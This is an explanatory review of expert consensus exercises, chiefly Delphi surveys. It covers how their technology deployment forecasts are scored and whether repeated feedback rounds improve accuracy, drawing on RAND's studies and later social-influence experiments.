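# How well expert consensus scenario exercises predict when technologies are deployed

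## What consensus exercises are and how their forecasts are scored

A consensus exercise combines a panel's judgements into a shared forecast, scenario or roadmap. Governments commission these exercises before funding research or infrastructure, and companies use them to decide which products to develop. The organisers often want a date, such as the year fusion power will reach the grid or driverless cars will go on sale. The best-known form is the Delphi survey, an anonymous questionnaire that the same panel answers in two or more rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

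Panels have produced dated forecasts in this way since the 1960s, and many of the dates have passed. Researchers can therefore check how close the forecasts came, and whether asking the experts again made the forecasts more accurate. Both checks depend on how researchers define a technology's arrival and how they measure a forecast's error.

### Origins at RAND

The Delphi survey came out of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, its researchers asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The work was openly published about ten years later in Dalkey and Helmer (1963), *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which presented the procedure as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. *Delphi Process*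 (Brown, 1968) reports that the experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and the third. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about three times the lowest at the end. This narrowing is usually called convergence, and it can happen around a wrong answer as easily as around a right one. In this case nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate, because the attack never took place.

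RAND's researchers wanted an alternative to the committee. Brown wrote that in a meeting one persuasive person can dominate, people want the group's approval, and few like to drop an opinion they have voiced in public. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reduced the alternative to three features: the organisers keep opinions anonymous, control what the panel sees between rounds, and express the group's view as a statistic.

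Gordon and Helmer (1964) applied the method to the long-range future in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The items included reliable weather forecasts, automated highways and mind reading.

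### A survey step by step

The organisers begin by choosing the panel, and many of the biases enter at this step. Brown suggested judging expertise by standing among peers, years of experience, access to information or self-ratings. In *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020) describe how they chose a panel for a survey on door-to-door air travel in 2035. They found candidates through personal contacts, conference lists and LinkedIn, and wrote to 113 people. Forty-three answered the first round and 38 the second. They point out that the panel was weighted heavily towards Germany.

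A consensus exercise can ask experts how likely something is in a given year, or when they expect an event to happen. Schmalz and colleagues fixed the year. They drew up 51 draft statements from a literature review and 18 interviews, then cut them to 17 so that busy people would finish the form. Each statement began "In 2035", and panellists rated its probability, impact and desirability on seven-point scales. Gordon and Helmer obtained dates indirectly. They had each expert spread probability over a series of time periods, then worked out the year by which that expert gave the event an even chance.

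After the first round, the organisers summarise the answers with a median and an interquartile range. Half the panel's dates fall before the median and half after it, and the interquartile range spans the middle half. Gordon and Helmer's panel gave a median of 1975 for reliable weather forecasts, with an interquartile range of 1972 to 1988.

The organisers then send the summary back to the panel as controlled feedback. In the air-travel survey, each panellist received a chart showing their own answer alongside the group's, and a digest of the reasons people had given. The first round had produced 504 written comments. RAND's organisers put more pressure on outliers by requiring panellists whose answers fell outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*).

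In the second round the panel answers again, and the organisers either stop or run more rounds. Schmalz and colleagues stopped at two, partly because they feared losing more participants, and counted a statement as agreed if the middle half of the answers spanned no more than one point on the scale. Gordon and Helmer ran more rounds, and their panel's answers changed in different ways. For chemical control of hereditary defects, the median moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. For widespread use of personality-changing drugs, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Across all the repeated questions, the typical final range was about five-eighths as wide as the first.

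Not all of that narrowing came from experts learning from each other. The membership of the panels changed, and Gordon and Helmer reworded many items between rounds to remove ambiguities. They could only guess how much the clearer wording had contributed.

Finally, the organizers publish the median of the final answers as the group's forecast. The median alone doesn't show how widely the answers varied. In the 1964 study, the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was on average about as wide as the distance from the present to the median date, and it extended further after the median than before it. For an event with a median date of 2000, then 36 years away, the middle half typically ran from 1988 to 2024.

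### Workshops, policy Delphis, roadmaps and hybrids

Some researchers use a panel's results to build scenarios, which describe possible futures and the paths to them, rather than to find a median. Schmalz and colleagues statistically grouped the seven statements that had passed the agreement test into three scenarios for travel in 2035. A scenario may include dates and probabilities, or neither.

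Most scenario work happens in workshops, where people talk face to face, usually once, and produce a collection of perspectives. A policy Delphi uses anonymous, repeated questionnaires, like a forecasting Delphi survey, but its organisers look for strong opposing views instead of consensus and set out the options for a decision-maker, typically over four or five rounds. A roadmap is a dated sequence of steps towards a deployment goal, usually agreed by industry, government and researchers. Its authors often control some of the steps, so its dates can be partly forecasts and partly promises.

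Many exercises mix these forms. *Employing a Modified Delphi Approach to Explore Scenarios* (Gahbauer, Wasserman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran on transport and land use in California in 2050. The team had three months, too little for a full Delphi survey by correspondence. It combined three online questionnaires with two video meetings. It recruited 18 experts from 155 candidates, and 14 of them took part in everything. The researchers wrote the four scenarios in advance by combining either low-density or denser building with transport built around either the car or many modes.

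The panel preferred the future with denser building and many ways to travel, which the researchers named "Easy to Get Around without a Car". In the second questionnaire, 94% said it best matched the state's social, economic and environmental goals. Only 6% ranked it the most likely future, and half ranked it the least likely. These experts could evidently distinguish what they wanted from what they expected, but experts asked only for "the vision for 2050" can't report the two separately.

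The second meeting then changed the ratings. The organisers asked the panel to assume that the preferred future had come about and to work backwards to the policies behind it, an exercise known as backcasting. Afterwards, the share ranking that future last fell from 50% to 41%. The share ranking denser, car-dependent cities most likely rose more, from 22% to 53%, or by about five people in a panel of this size. Gahbauer and colleagues suspect that one panellist influenced the ratings by warning that California could aim for the good scenario and "sleepwalk" into the congested one. Each meeting ran as two separate sessions, so only about half the panel can have heard the remark first-hand. In a Delphi survey, the whole panel would have seen it only as an unsigned line in a summary, if at all. Overall, the panel agreed less in the third questionnaire than in the first two.

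### What counts as arrival

A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" could refer to any of three stages of deployment: technical capability (the technology works), commercial availability (customers can buy or use it) or market share (it makes up a stated part of sales, travel or the fleet). It helps to distinguish these stages because decades may separate them.

The 1964 items mixed the stages. One chart of the science panel's forecasts gave dates for the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting hereditary defects, the "economically useful" desalination of sea water, and the "widespread and socially widely accepted" use of personality-changing drugs. Gordon and Helmer also admitted that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something bound to happen gradually. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise lists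 invention, timing and rate of diffusion as separate things to predict in its definition of technology forecasting.

Automated driving needs a second scale because "self-driving" covers several different abilities. The commonly used scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
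| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road constantly and be ready to act |
| 3 | Drives itself in defined conditions | Take over when the vehicle requests it |
| 4 | Drives itself in defined places or conditions, and can stop safely on its own | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

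The largest practical step is from Level 2, where a human must supervise at every moment, to Level 4, where no human needs to. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle that carries passengers for hire. A forecast has to specify both the level, which describes what a vehicle can do, and the stage, which describes how far it has spread. "Level 4 by 2020" could mean a test car on closed streets or a tenth of all urban trips. How accurate the automated-vehicle panels of the 2010s appear depends a good deal on which meaning the scorer picks.

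### Scoring a dated forecast

In an invented example, a 2015 panel forecasts when cities will be able to buy a driverless shuttle bus. The median answer is 2025, and the middle half of the answers runs from 2022 to 2030. The first city buys one in 2028.

The timing error is the actual year minus the forecast year, here 2028 − 2025 = +3. A positive number means the technology arrived later than forecast. The actual year still falls within the forecast interval of 2022 to 2030. The same panel's forecast would get a different error if it were scored against a different stage. If a prototype had already worked in 2023, someone scoring technical capability would record −2. If shuttles reached a tenth of bus sales in 2037, someone scoring market share would record +12.

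A single timing error is weak evidence about a method, so scoring depends on the pattern over many forecasts. If experts name the year by which an event has an even chance of having happened, about half the events should come early and half late. When nearly all come late, the panel was too optimistic, however small the individual errors. The interquartile range measures how far the experts disagree, not how unsure each of them is, so a panel of like-minded people can have a very narrow range and miss every time. Gordon and Helmer therefore also asked three of their panels for the year by which they were 90% confident the event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. At that ratio, the shuttle panel, which in 2015 put its even-chance year ten years ahead, would have put its 90% year at 2033.

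Some forecast events have still not happened at the time of scoring. If an event forecast for 2020 has not happened by the end of 2026, the error is at least six years and grows until the event happens. Leaving out such cases makes the panel look more accurate than it was. Suppose a panel forecast three events for 2020, and one happened in 2021, one happened in 2022, and the third has not happened by the end of 2026. The average error is 1.5 years for the first two events, but at least three years for all three.

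Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different measure, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the shuttle panel had also put a 75% probability on a purchase by the end of 2027, its score would be (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625, because no purchase took place. Had a city bought one in time, the score would have been (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. A panel whose 75% forecasts come true three times in four averages 0.1875 on them, which is better than the benchmark.

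Audits of old technology surveys, including Japan's national ones, often report a realization rate instead: the share of forecast developments that had happened by the time of the audit, on time or not. The shuttle counts as a success on this measure, and would still count if the first sale had come in 2044 and the audit in 2045. Suppose a panel expected ten developments by 2000, and by 2030 seven have happened, three on time and four about twenty years late. The realization rate is 70%, but only 30% arrived on time. A later audit cannot lower the rate unless the auditors revise earlier verdicts. The rate is useful for checking whether a panel picked developments that were possible and that people wanted, but planners who need dates cannot use it to judge how punctual the forecasts were.

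Loose wording can make any of these measures unreliable. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two fellow futurists had published in 1997, and judged 71 to be on track. Other futurists rated the same forecasts lower, averaging 3.42 on a five-point scale against his 4.05. Hines attributed part of the gap to undefined words in the forecasts, such as "widespread", "commonplace" and "routine". He also cites Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, who checked 34 forecasts from 1967 some thirty years later and counted 23 right and 11 wrong. Such a tally leaves out how hard each forecast was and how late the correct ones came true.

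### Whether scenarios should be scored at all

Many people who run these exercises would object to scoring the forecasts at all. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures, as opposed to "predicting" a single one. Hines argues that "utility still trumps accuracy", because a wrong forecast may make people think and act, while a correct one that is filed away achieves nothing. The National Research Council holds that a forecast can succeed without being accurate if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, proposes judging a forecast by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from uncertainty that more work could remove.

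A forecast can be right or wrong even when it influences the event it predicts. Carmakers, parts suppliers and regulators, for example, may each hesitate until the others move, and a forecast date they all accept can get them started. It may seem odd to score such a forecast as though the panel were an outside observer, but Gordon and Helmer answered this objection. Let f(x) be the probability that an event happens once a panel has announced the probability x. If the announcement encourages people to act, f rises with x, and if it discourages them, f falls. In either case, if f has no sudden jumps, at least one value satisfies f(x) = x, and a panel that announces this value makes a forecast that remains true after publication. Suppose f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. Announcing 40% produces a probability of 40%. Announcing 80% to rally everyone produces only 60%, so the panel has overstated the odds even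 though its announcement helped. The objection keeps some force when f is steep enough for several values to satisfy the equation, since the panel cannot then choose among them on accuracy alone.

People use the dates from these exercises, whatever the organisers intended. Gordon and Helmer wrote that predictions twenty or even fifty years ahead affect current decisions on defence, urban renewal and resources, and gave this as their reason for trying to improve such predictions. Brown describes a survey at the engineering company TRW in which 27 technologists listed about 400 expected events with dates, for planners throughout the firm to use. The 18 large organisations that sponsored Hines's project understood that the future holds a range of possibilities, but still insisted that the team "take our best shot" at 2025 because they had research budgets to allocate. A transport agency that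 takes 2025 from a roadmap and writes it into a budget or a rule will face the consequences if the technology comes in 2035.

The National Research Council's test has the same problem as scoring for accuracy, because it too requires hindsight. The council concedes that nobody can otherwise tell whether a decision was good. When a decision's value depends on timing, as it does for a road, a factory or a training programme, an error in the date is a large part of what makes the decision bad. Sackman (1974) gave a much harsher verdict on the method in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published. Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and would keep it at most as an informal aid to thinking.

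The defence holds up best for scenarios that carry no dates or probabilities. Those should be judged by whether the people who used them planned better than people who did not. Once an exercise attaches a date or probability to a future, others can check that claim and will rely on it. The UCLA panel falls in between because its members ranked possible futures but gave no probabilities. If California in 2050 turns out dense and congested with cars, just over half of them will have put the right future first in their final ranking, but nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for them.

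## Why repeated rounds could reduce or increase error, in theory

A second round can change a panel's forecast only if some panellists change their answers or stop answering. Whether the forecast improves depends on which panellists change their answers, by how much and in which direction. A round can make the typical panellist more accurate but the panel's joint forecast less accurate, as a short piece of algebra shows.

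### Individual error and group error

The algebra uses squared errors, so early and late misses don't cancel out and large misses count for more. Each panellist's error is the gap between their answer and the panel's mean, plus the gap between the mean and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged over the panel, the cross terms vanish, because the gaps to the mean add up to zero. This leaves an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

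squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − variance of the answers

Suppose three panellists say that a technology will arrive in 2020, 2022 and 2027, but it arrives in 2030. Their squared errors are 100, 64 and 9, which average 57.7. The variance of their answers is 8.7. The mean answer is 2023, seven years early, so its squared error is 49, which equals 57.7 − 8.7.

The organisers now show the panel its median, 2022, and ask again. The first panellist moves up to 2022, the second stays there, and the third comes down to 2024. The average individual error falls to 54.7, but the variance falls by more, to 0.9, so the group's error rises to 53.8. The most accurate panellist moved three years away from the truth and the least accurate moved only two years towards it, so the group's average estimate is now further from the truth.

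Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, restate the identity in terms of changes, so that the change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Here that is −3.0 = 4.8 − 7.8. When answers converge, variance falls, so individual error falls by more than group error or rises by less. Individuals gain as long as the group's error rises by less than the variance falls. But if all three panellists had settled on 2022, both errors would have been 64, higher than in the first round.

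The median was 2022 in both rounds. Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that the median stays the same even if every panellist moves to it, and shifts only if some panellists cross it. A survey's answers can therefore converge strongly while its published median date stays the same. A researcher may find that the second round increased error when scoring the survey's means, but had no effect when scoring its medians.

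If the technology had arrived in 2020, the same moves would have reduced the group's error from 9 to 7.1. In the formal model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether influence helps or harms also depends on how diverse the answers are at the start and how far they are from the truth. For technology dates, there is some reason to expect influence to make the mean less accurate. The answers usually trail off further on the late side, as they did in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the mean tends to be later than the median. Pulling everyone towards the median then makes the mean earlier, which increases its error if technologies tend to arrive later than predicted.

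*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) warns against reading the identity as a reason to want more disagreement. The group's squared error can't be negative, so the variance can't exceed the average individual squared error, and a panel with very diverse answers must also have large individual errors. More variance reduces the group's error only if the average individual error rises by less than the variance does. If the first panellist had said 2010 instead of 2020, the variance would have risen from 8.7 to 50.9, but the group's squared error would have more than doubled, to 106.8.

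### What averaging leaves in place

Enlarging a panel improves its accuracy less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert's error has standard deviation σ, and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of n answers is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If 200 experts make independent errors with a standard deviation (σ) of six years, the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.4 years. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, it is about 4.25 years. At that correlation, the figure is 4.45 years for ten experts and stays above 4.24 for a panel of any size. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. By that formula, the 200 experts are equivalent to about two independent judges.

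A correlation of 0.5 may be somewhat high, but it is not unreasonable. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels whose experts had given ranges for quantities with known true values. Where the true value fell within each expert's range had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. Cooke notes that panellists often have similar training, follow the same literature and know each other. The panels did not forecast technology dates, but if errors in such forecasts were equally correlated, 200 experts would be about as informative as two and a half independent experts.

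Adding panel members does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If the whole panel underestimates by eight years how long regulators will take, the mean will be eight years early. Another round won't reveal the mistake unless somebody brings new information, because the feedback consists of answers that share that error. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, add that the apparent consensus may make people more confident in the biased answer.

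According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), access to other people's predictions also makes a crowd's predictions more positively correlated and can reduce its accuracy. The higher correlation isn't harmful in itself, though. If every panellist moves halfway to the group's mean, the answers become much more alike, but the mean and its error stay the same. The mean changes only when some first-round answers influence the second round more than others.

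In the example, the answer of 2022 had 87% of the weight in the second-round mean, because one panellist kept it, the first panellist adopted it and the third moved three-fifths of the way towards it. The first-round answer of 2027 had the other 13%, and 2020 had none. The panellist who said 2022 gained this influence because their answer was in the middle, not because they knew more. Pilgrim and Becker call a link between influence and averageness "herding", and a link between influence and accuracy "calibration". In their model, the group's error rises when herding outweighs calibration and usually falls when the reverse is true. Too much calibration can also increase error, because a panel that defers to one or two people loses the benefit of averaging, and even its most accurate member may be less accurate than the mean of the whole group.

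### The case for another round

Dalkey divided panellists into "holdouts", who keep their first answer, and "swingers", who change it. If the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the whole group's mean, and the swingers move towards the group's mean, the group's mean shifts towards the holdouts' and generally improves. For example, suppose three panellists answer 2020, 2022 and 2027, and the technology is deployed in 2030. If the third panellist holds firm while the other two move to 2022 and 2023, the group's mean rises from 2023 to 2024 and its squared error falls from 49 to 36. The median also improves, from 2022 to 2023.

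This argument holds only if better-informed panellists change their estimates less than the others. They may well do so, if people who know a subject are more confident and confident people move less. But confidence also comes from temperament, seniority or a stake in the outcome. Bolger and colleagues treat the link between confidence and accuracy as an open question, and without that link the round moves the group towards its most stubborn members, whether or not they are right. Bolger and Wright (2011) put the requirement more generally in *Improving the Delphi process*: people further from the truth must change their opinions more than people closer to it, and the overall movement must be towards the truth.

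Written reasons are a better guide than confidence. Panellists who see only a median of 2022 can't tell why a colleague said 2027. If that colleague explains that safety approval takes three years after the first working prototype, the others can check the claim, and it may persuade them even if only one panellist made it. Bolger and Wright recommend collecting detailed reasons and making sure the panel evaluates all of them. They also cite research showing that people usually give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to other people's, so some panellists who should change their estimates will need encouragement.

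Anonymity should help because it hides rank and keeps talkative people from dominating. Dalkey observed that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. A panellist who reads an unsigned comment has to judge it by its content. This protection is incomplete, since Bolger and Wright suggest that a stated level of confidence can itself signal status.

### The case against another round

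Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform. People may move towards the majority because they don't want to be the odd one out, or because they assume so many colleagues must know something. The second reason is sound if the colleagues reached their answers independently. But if they all took their date from the same industry roadmap, the median counts that one source many times.

The procedure can add to this pressure. RAND required only outliers to defend their answers, which made agreement the easier option. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (Le Pira, Inturri and colleagues, 2017) describes a process in which organisers ask panellists to align their views with the range covering the middle half of the answers, then measure how far the panel agrees. The paper deals with cycling policy, where the aim was a plan that stakeholders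 could accept. In forecasting, agreement does not make a date correct, and the same instruction would push out an informed minority as well as an uninformed one.

The first median may also act as an anchor that people adjust from, but not far enough. This is a problem because the first median depends partly on who happened to join the panel and how they read the question. Dalkey worried that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer, and proposed telling panellists only where they ranked in the group, so they would have no exact figure to aim for.

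A panel can appear to converge because members drop out. If the panellist who said 2027 doesn't return, and nobody else changes their mind, the variance falls from 8.7 to 1 and the group's error rises from 49 to 81. Panellists with outlying forecasts may be especially likely to leave if the organisers ask them for extra written work. The table compares this case with the other versions of the example.

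| Version | Answers | Median | Average individual error | Variance | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2020, 2022, 2027 | 2022 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 49.0 |
| Panel drawn to the median | 2022, 2022, 2024 | 2022 | 54.7 | 0.9 | 53.8 |
| Best-informed member holds out | 2022, 2023, 2027 | 2023 | 40.7 | 4.7 | 36.0 |
| Best-informed member drops out | 2020, 2022 | 2021 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 |

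Estimates converge in all three second rounds, but the group's forecast improves in only one. Ranking the rounds by how much the estimates converged would put the most accurate round last.

Many deployment panels include stakeholders, some of whom have a reason to answer dishonestly because they gain from a particular date. A start-up raising money benefits if investors expect its product soon, while a firm that wants regulators to wait benefits from a late date. Bolger and colleagues list such personal and political "games" among the ways in which groups lose accuracy. Reporting the median limits one person's influence. For example, if the third panellist says 2040 instead of 2027, the mean jumps from 2023 to 2027.3 but the median stays at 2022. The median gives no protection when most of the panel has the same interest, as may happen when an industry writes its own roadmap. Repeated rounds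 also let a strategic panellist see where the group stands before giving a final answer, and anonymity stops the others from discounting that panellist's answer because of its source.

### Why deployment dates tend to be early

These mechanisms could make a forecast date earlier or later. Deployment also requires several conditions to be met together, which pushes forecasts towards early dates. For a robotaxi service to open in a city by a given year, the vehicle must drive safely there without supervision, the regulator must permit it, an insurer must cover it, the operator must be able to pay for the fleet, and passengers must be willing to ride. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met in time, and the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a 50% chance of meeting all five, each would need a chance of about 87%.

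The effect on dates is even larger. If each of the five conditions independently has an even chance of being met by 2025, an expert who considers only one of them will answer 2025. The chance that all five are met by then is about 3%.

Real conditions are rarely independent. A successful trial may reassure the regulator, the insurer and the passengers at once. With five conditions at 80% each, the joint probability could be as high as 80%, if all five always fail together, or as low as zero, if no two ever do. There may also be several routes to the same event. If three companies each had an independent 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. The argument from joint conditions is therefore weaker for forecasts of the first service anywhere than for forecasts of a stated share of a country's travel, which needs the conditions to hold in many places.

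A panel can agree on an estimate that is far too high. For example, five specialists might each assess the condition they know best, assume that the other four will be met, and answer 80%. Because they all agree, they would have no reason to revise their answers in a second round, and the panel would publish 80%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five are met is only about 33%. Written reasons could expose the mistake, because each specialist would read about obstacles to the four conditions they had assumed would be met.

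*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found signs of this kind of optimism in national technology surveys from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998). The higher panellists rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were, and among those who rated themselves highest, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributed the bias to the experts' involvement in their fields and their tendency to underestimate the problems of realisation and diffusion. The surveys were only nine and four years old, so Tichy was presumably comparing these experts mostly with other panellists and not with actual outcomes. The pattern is still a problem for the holdout argument, because if the people who feel most expert are both the most optimistic and the ones who hold firm, another round will pull the panel towards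 an earlier date.

### Predictions for the evidence to test

If this theory is right, the effect of another round should vary in ways that experiments and old surveys can check:

- The spread of answers should shrink more reliably than the group's error, and individuals should improve more often than the group's forecast does.
- Rounds should help most on questions where the people who keep their answers were more accurate to begin with. That is more likely where experts have had past forecasts checked than for dates decades ahead.
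- Feedback that includes reasons should work better than a median alone, especially when different panellists know about different obstacles.
- Rounds should do little about a bias the whole panel shares. If first-round dates are mostly too early, final dates should be mostly too early as well, and by more for market share than for technical capability.
- Some of the convergence should disappear when researchers compare only the people who answered every round.
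- Panels dominated by people with a stake in an early date should stay optimistic however many rounds they complete.

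## Controlled experiments on group rounds and on scenarios

Testing whether a second round makes a panel more accurate requires questions whose answers the panel has to estimate but the experimenter can check. RAND began a large set of such experiments in 1968, four years after Gordon and Helmer published their forecasts.

### RAND's almanac questions

Dalkey and colleagues paid students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate almanac facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students took part. In the standard design, a group answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again.

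The second round changed the group's median on 140 of 220 questions, moving it closer to the truth on 89 and further away on 51. Each of the eleven groups in this count had at least as many medians improve as worsen. Still, on about six questions in ten, the second round left the median unchanged or made it worse. The gains were also small, partly because many medians were already close to the truth. Dalkey found that when a group started out very accurate, any change was likely to be for the worse.

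The answers converged much more than they improved. In the first round, the average error rose with the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a sign that the median might be far off. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error than in the first round. Someone who sees only the final range of a Delphi survey will probably trust the median too much, so it helps to ask for the first-round range as well.

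Dalkey also tested whether people's answers improve when they think again without feedback. Two groups answered their 20 questions twice. The first group's median answer improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9, while the second group's improved on 4 and got worse on 7. Both groups then saw feedback and answered a third time. This time the first group improved on 6 questions and got worse on 6, while the second improved on 9 and got worse on 5. Dalkey thought these results clearly favoured feedback, but two groups and 40 questions are weak evidence for that conclusion.

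Asking for ranges instead of single numbers may help more. When 30 students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, the median improved on 10 questions and got worse on one, the best result of the series. That experiment had no control group. In an experiment with one, the students who gave ranges improved on 14 questions and got worse on 5, while those who gave single numbers improved on 7 and got worse on 1.

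The experiments offer little support for relying on the panellists who feel most expert. Dalkey picked out the students who rated themselves highest, but this subgroup was never reliably more accurate than the whole group. The correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65, depending on the group. Self-ratings were more useful for comparing questions than people, because the group's error was smaller on questions where its average confidence was higher. An organiser could use a panel's average self-rating to flag the forecast dates that deserve least trust.

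### Delphi surveys against averages and open discussion

RAND designed the Delphi survey to replace the committee, so Dalkey compared the two. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, discussing half the questions face to face and answering the other half by questionnaire. The questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussions on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, 23 students first went through a round of feedback, which improved 8 medians and worsened 4. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved 9 medians and worsened 8.

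Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell that used real forecasts. Graduate students predicted 16 economic indices over a short period, some in Delphi groups and some in groups that could work however they liked. After four rounds, the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and the others on 2. Campbell then brought each group together to talk. Discussion made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in 7 cases out of 9, but improved the other groups' forecasts in 6 out of 9. One explanation is that the Delphi groups had already pooled most of what they knew and had little to gain from talking.

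Thirty years after these experiments, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted the published comparisons of Delphi with other methods in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi groups beat "statistical groups", where researchers average the answers of people who never interact. They lost in two studies and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured group methods.

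Delphi's 12 wins to 2 over the average of people who never interact are the best evidence for extra rounds, because that average is roughly what a survey would publish if it stopped after the first round. But the count doesn't show how large the wins were, and Dalkey's were small. Rowe and Wright also warn that the results are hard to generalise because the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, there were few validation studies, and these often left out the conditions that mattered. Sackman had argued in 1974 that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles. By 1999 the experiments favoured the method, but they had mostly tested a simplified version of it.

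### When seeing other people's estimates helps

More recent experiments have used larger samples and reached conflicting results. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's mean, everyone's answers, or nothing. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the true value, and more for closer ones.

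When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's answers and closer to the edge, and the students became more confident. A government consulting such a panel would therefore see more agreement and confidence without better accuracy.

The feedback in this experiment was a poor guide, however, because a few students guessed far too high and inflated the arithmetic mean. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, for example, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644, while the median was 130. Across all the questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues therefore scored the groups by the geometric mean, which extreme answers affect much less, but they still showed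 students the arithmetic mean. This may have helped slightly, because most students had guessed too low and the inflated figure pulled them upwards. A Delphi survey that feeds back medians would avoid the problem.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to networks of 40 or to a control condition without social information. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while everyone in a centralised network saw the answers of one central person. Participants made three attempts at tasks such as guessing the calories in a plate of food. Centola told Penn Engineering that they were paid only for accuracy. The mean estimate improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

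The improvement came from more accurate people changing their answers less, as Dalkey had seen among the holdouts. This gave them more influence on the final mean, even though everyone had the same number of contacts. In the centralised networks, the central person's influence depended on their position, regardless of how much they knew.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, talked for a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, and finally answered all eight again alone. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. On the questions that the groups had not discussed,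 answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3%.

The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups. A single group of five was no more accurate than the average of five independent answers. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart, so averaging across groups still cancelled out some of the errors. Taking each revised answer from a different group, instead of all five from the same group, cut the error by a further 26%. Most consensus exercises use one panel, where Navajas and colleagues found no gain. An organiser with 40 experts might do better to split them into eight separate panels and average the results, though these experiments did not test this with technology dates.

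| Experiment | Group | What people saw or did | Group's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | 12 students | Saw the mean or all answers, four times | No significant change |
| Becker, Brackbill and Centola, decentralised | 40 people | Saw the answers of an equal number of contacts, twice | More accurate |
| Becker, Brackbill and Centola, centralised | 40 people | Saw one central person's answers, twice | Less accurate |
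| Navajas and colleagues | 5 people | Talked for a minute and agreed on an answer | More accurate when averaged over three or more groups |

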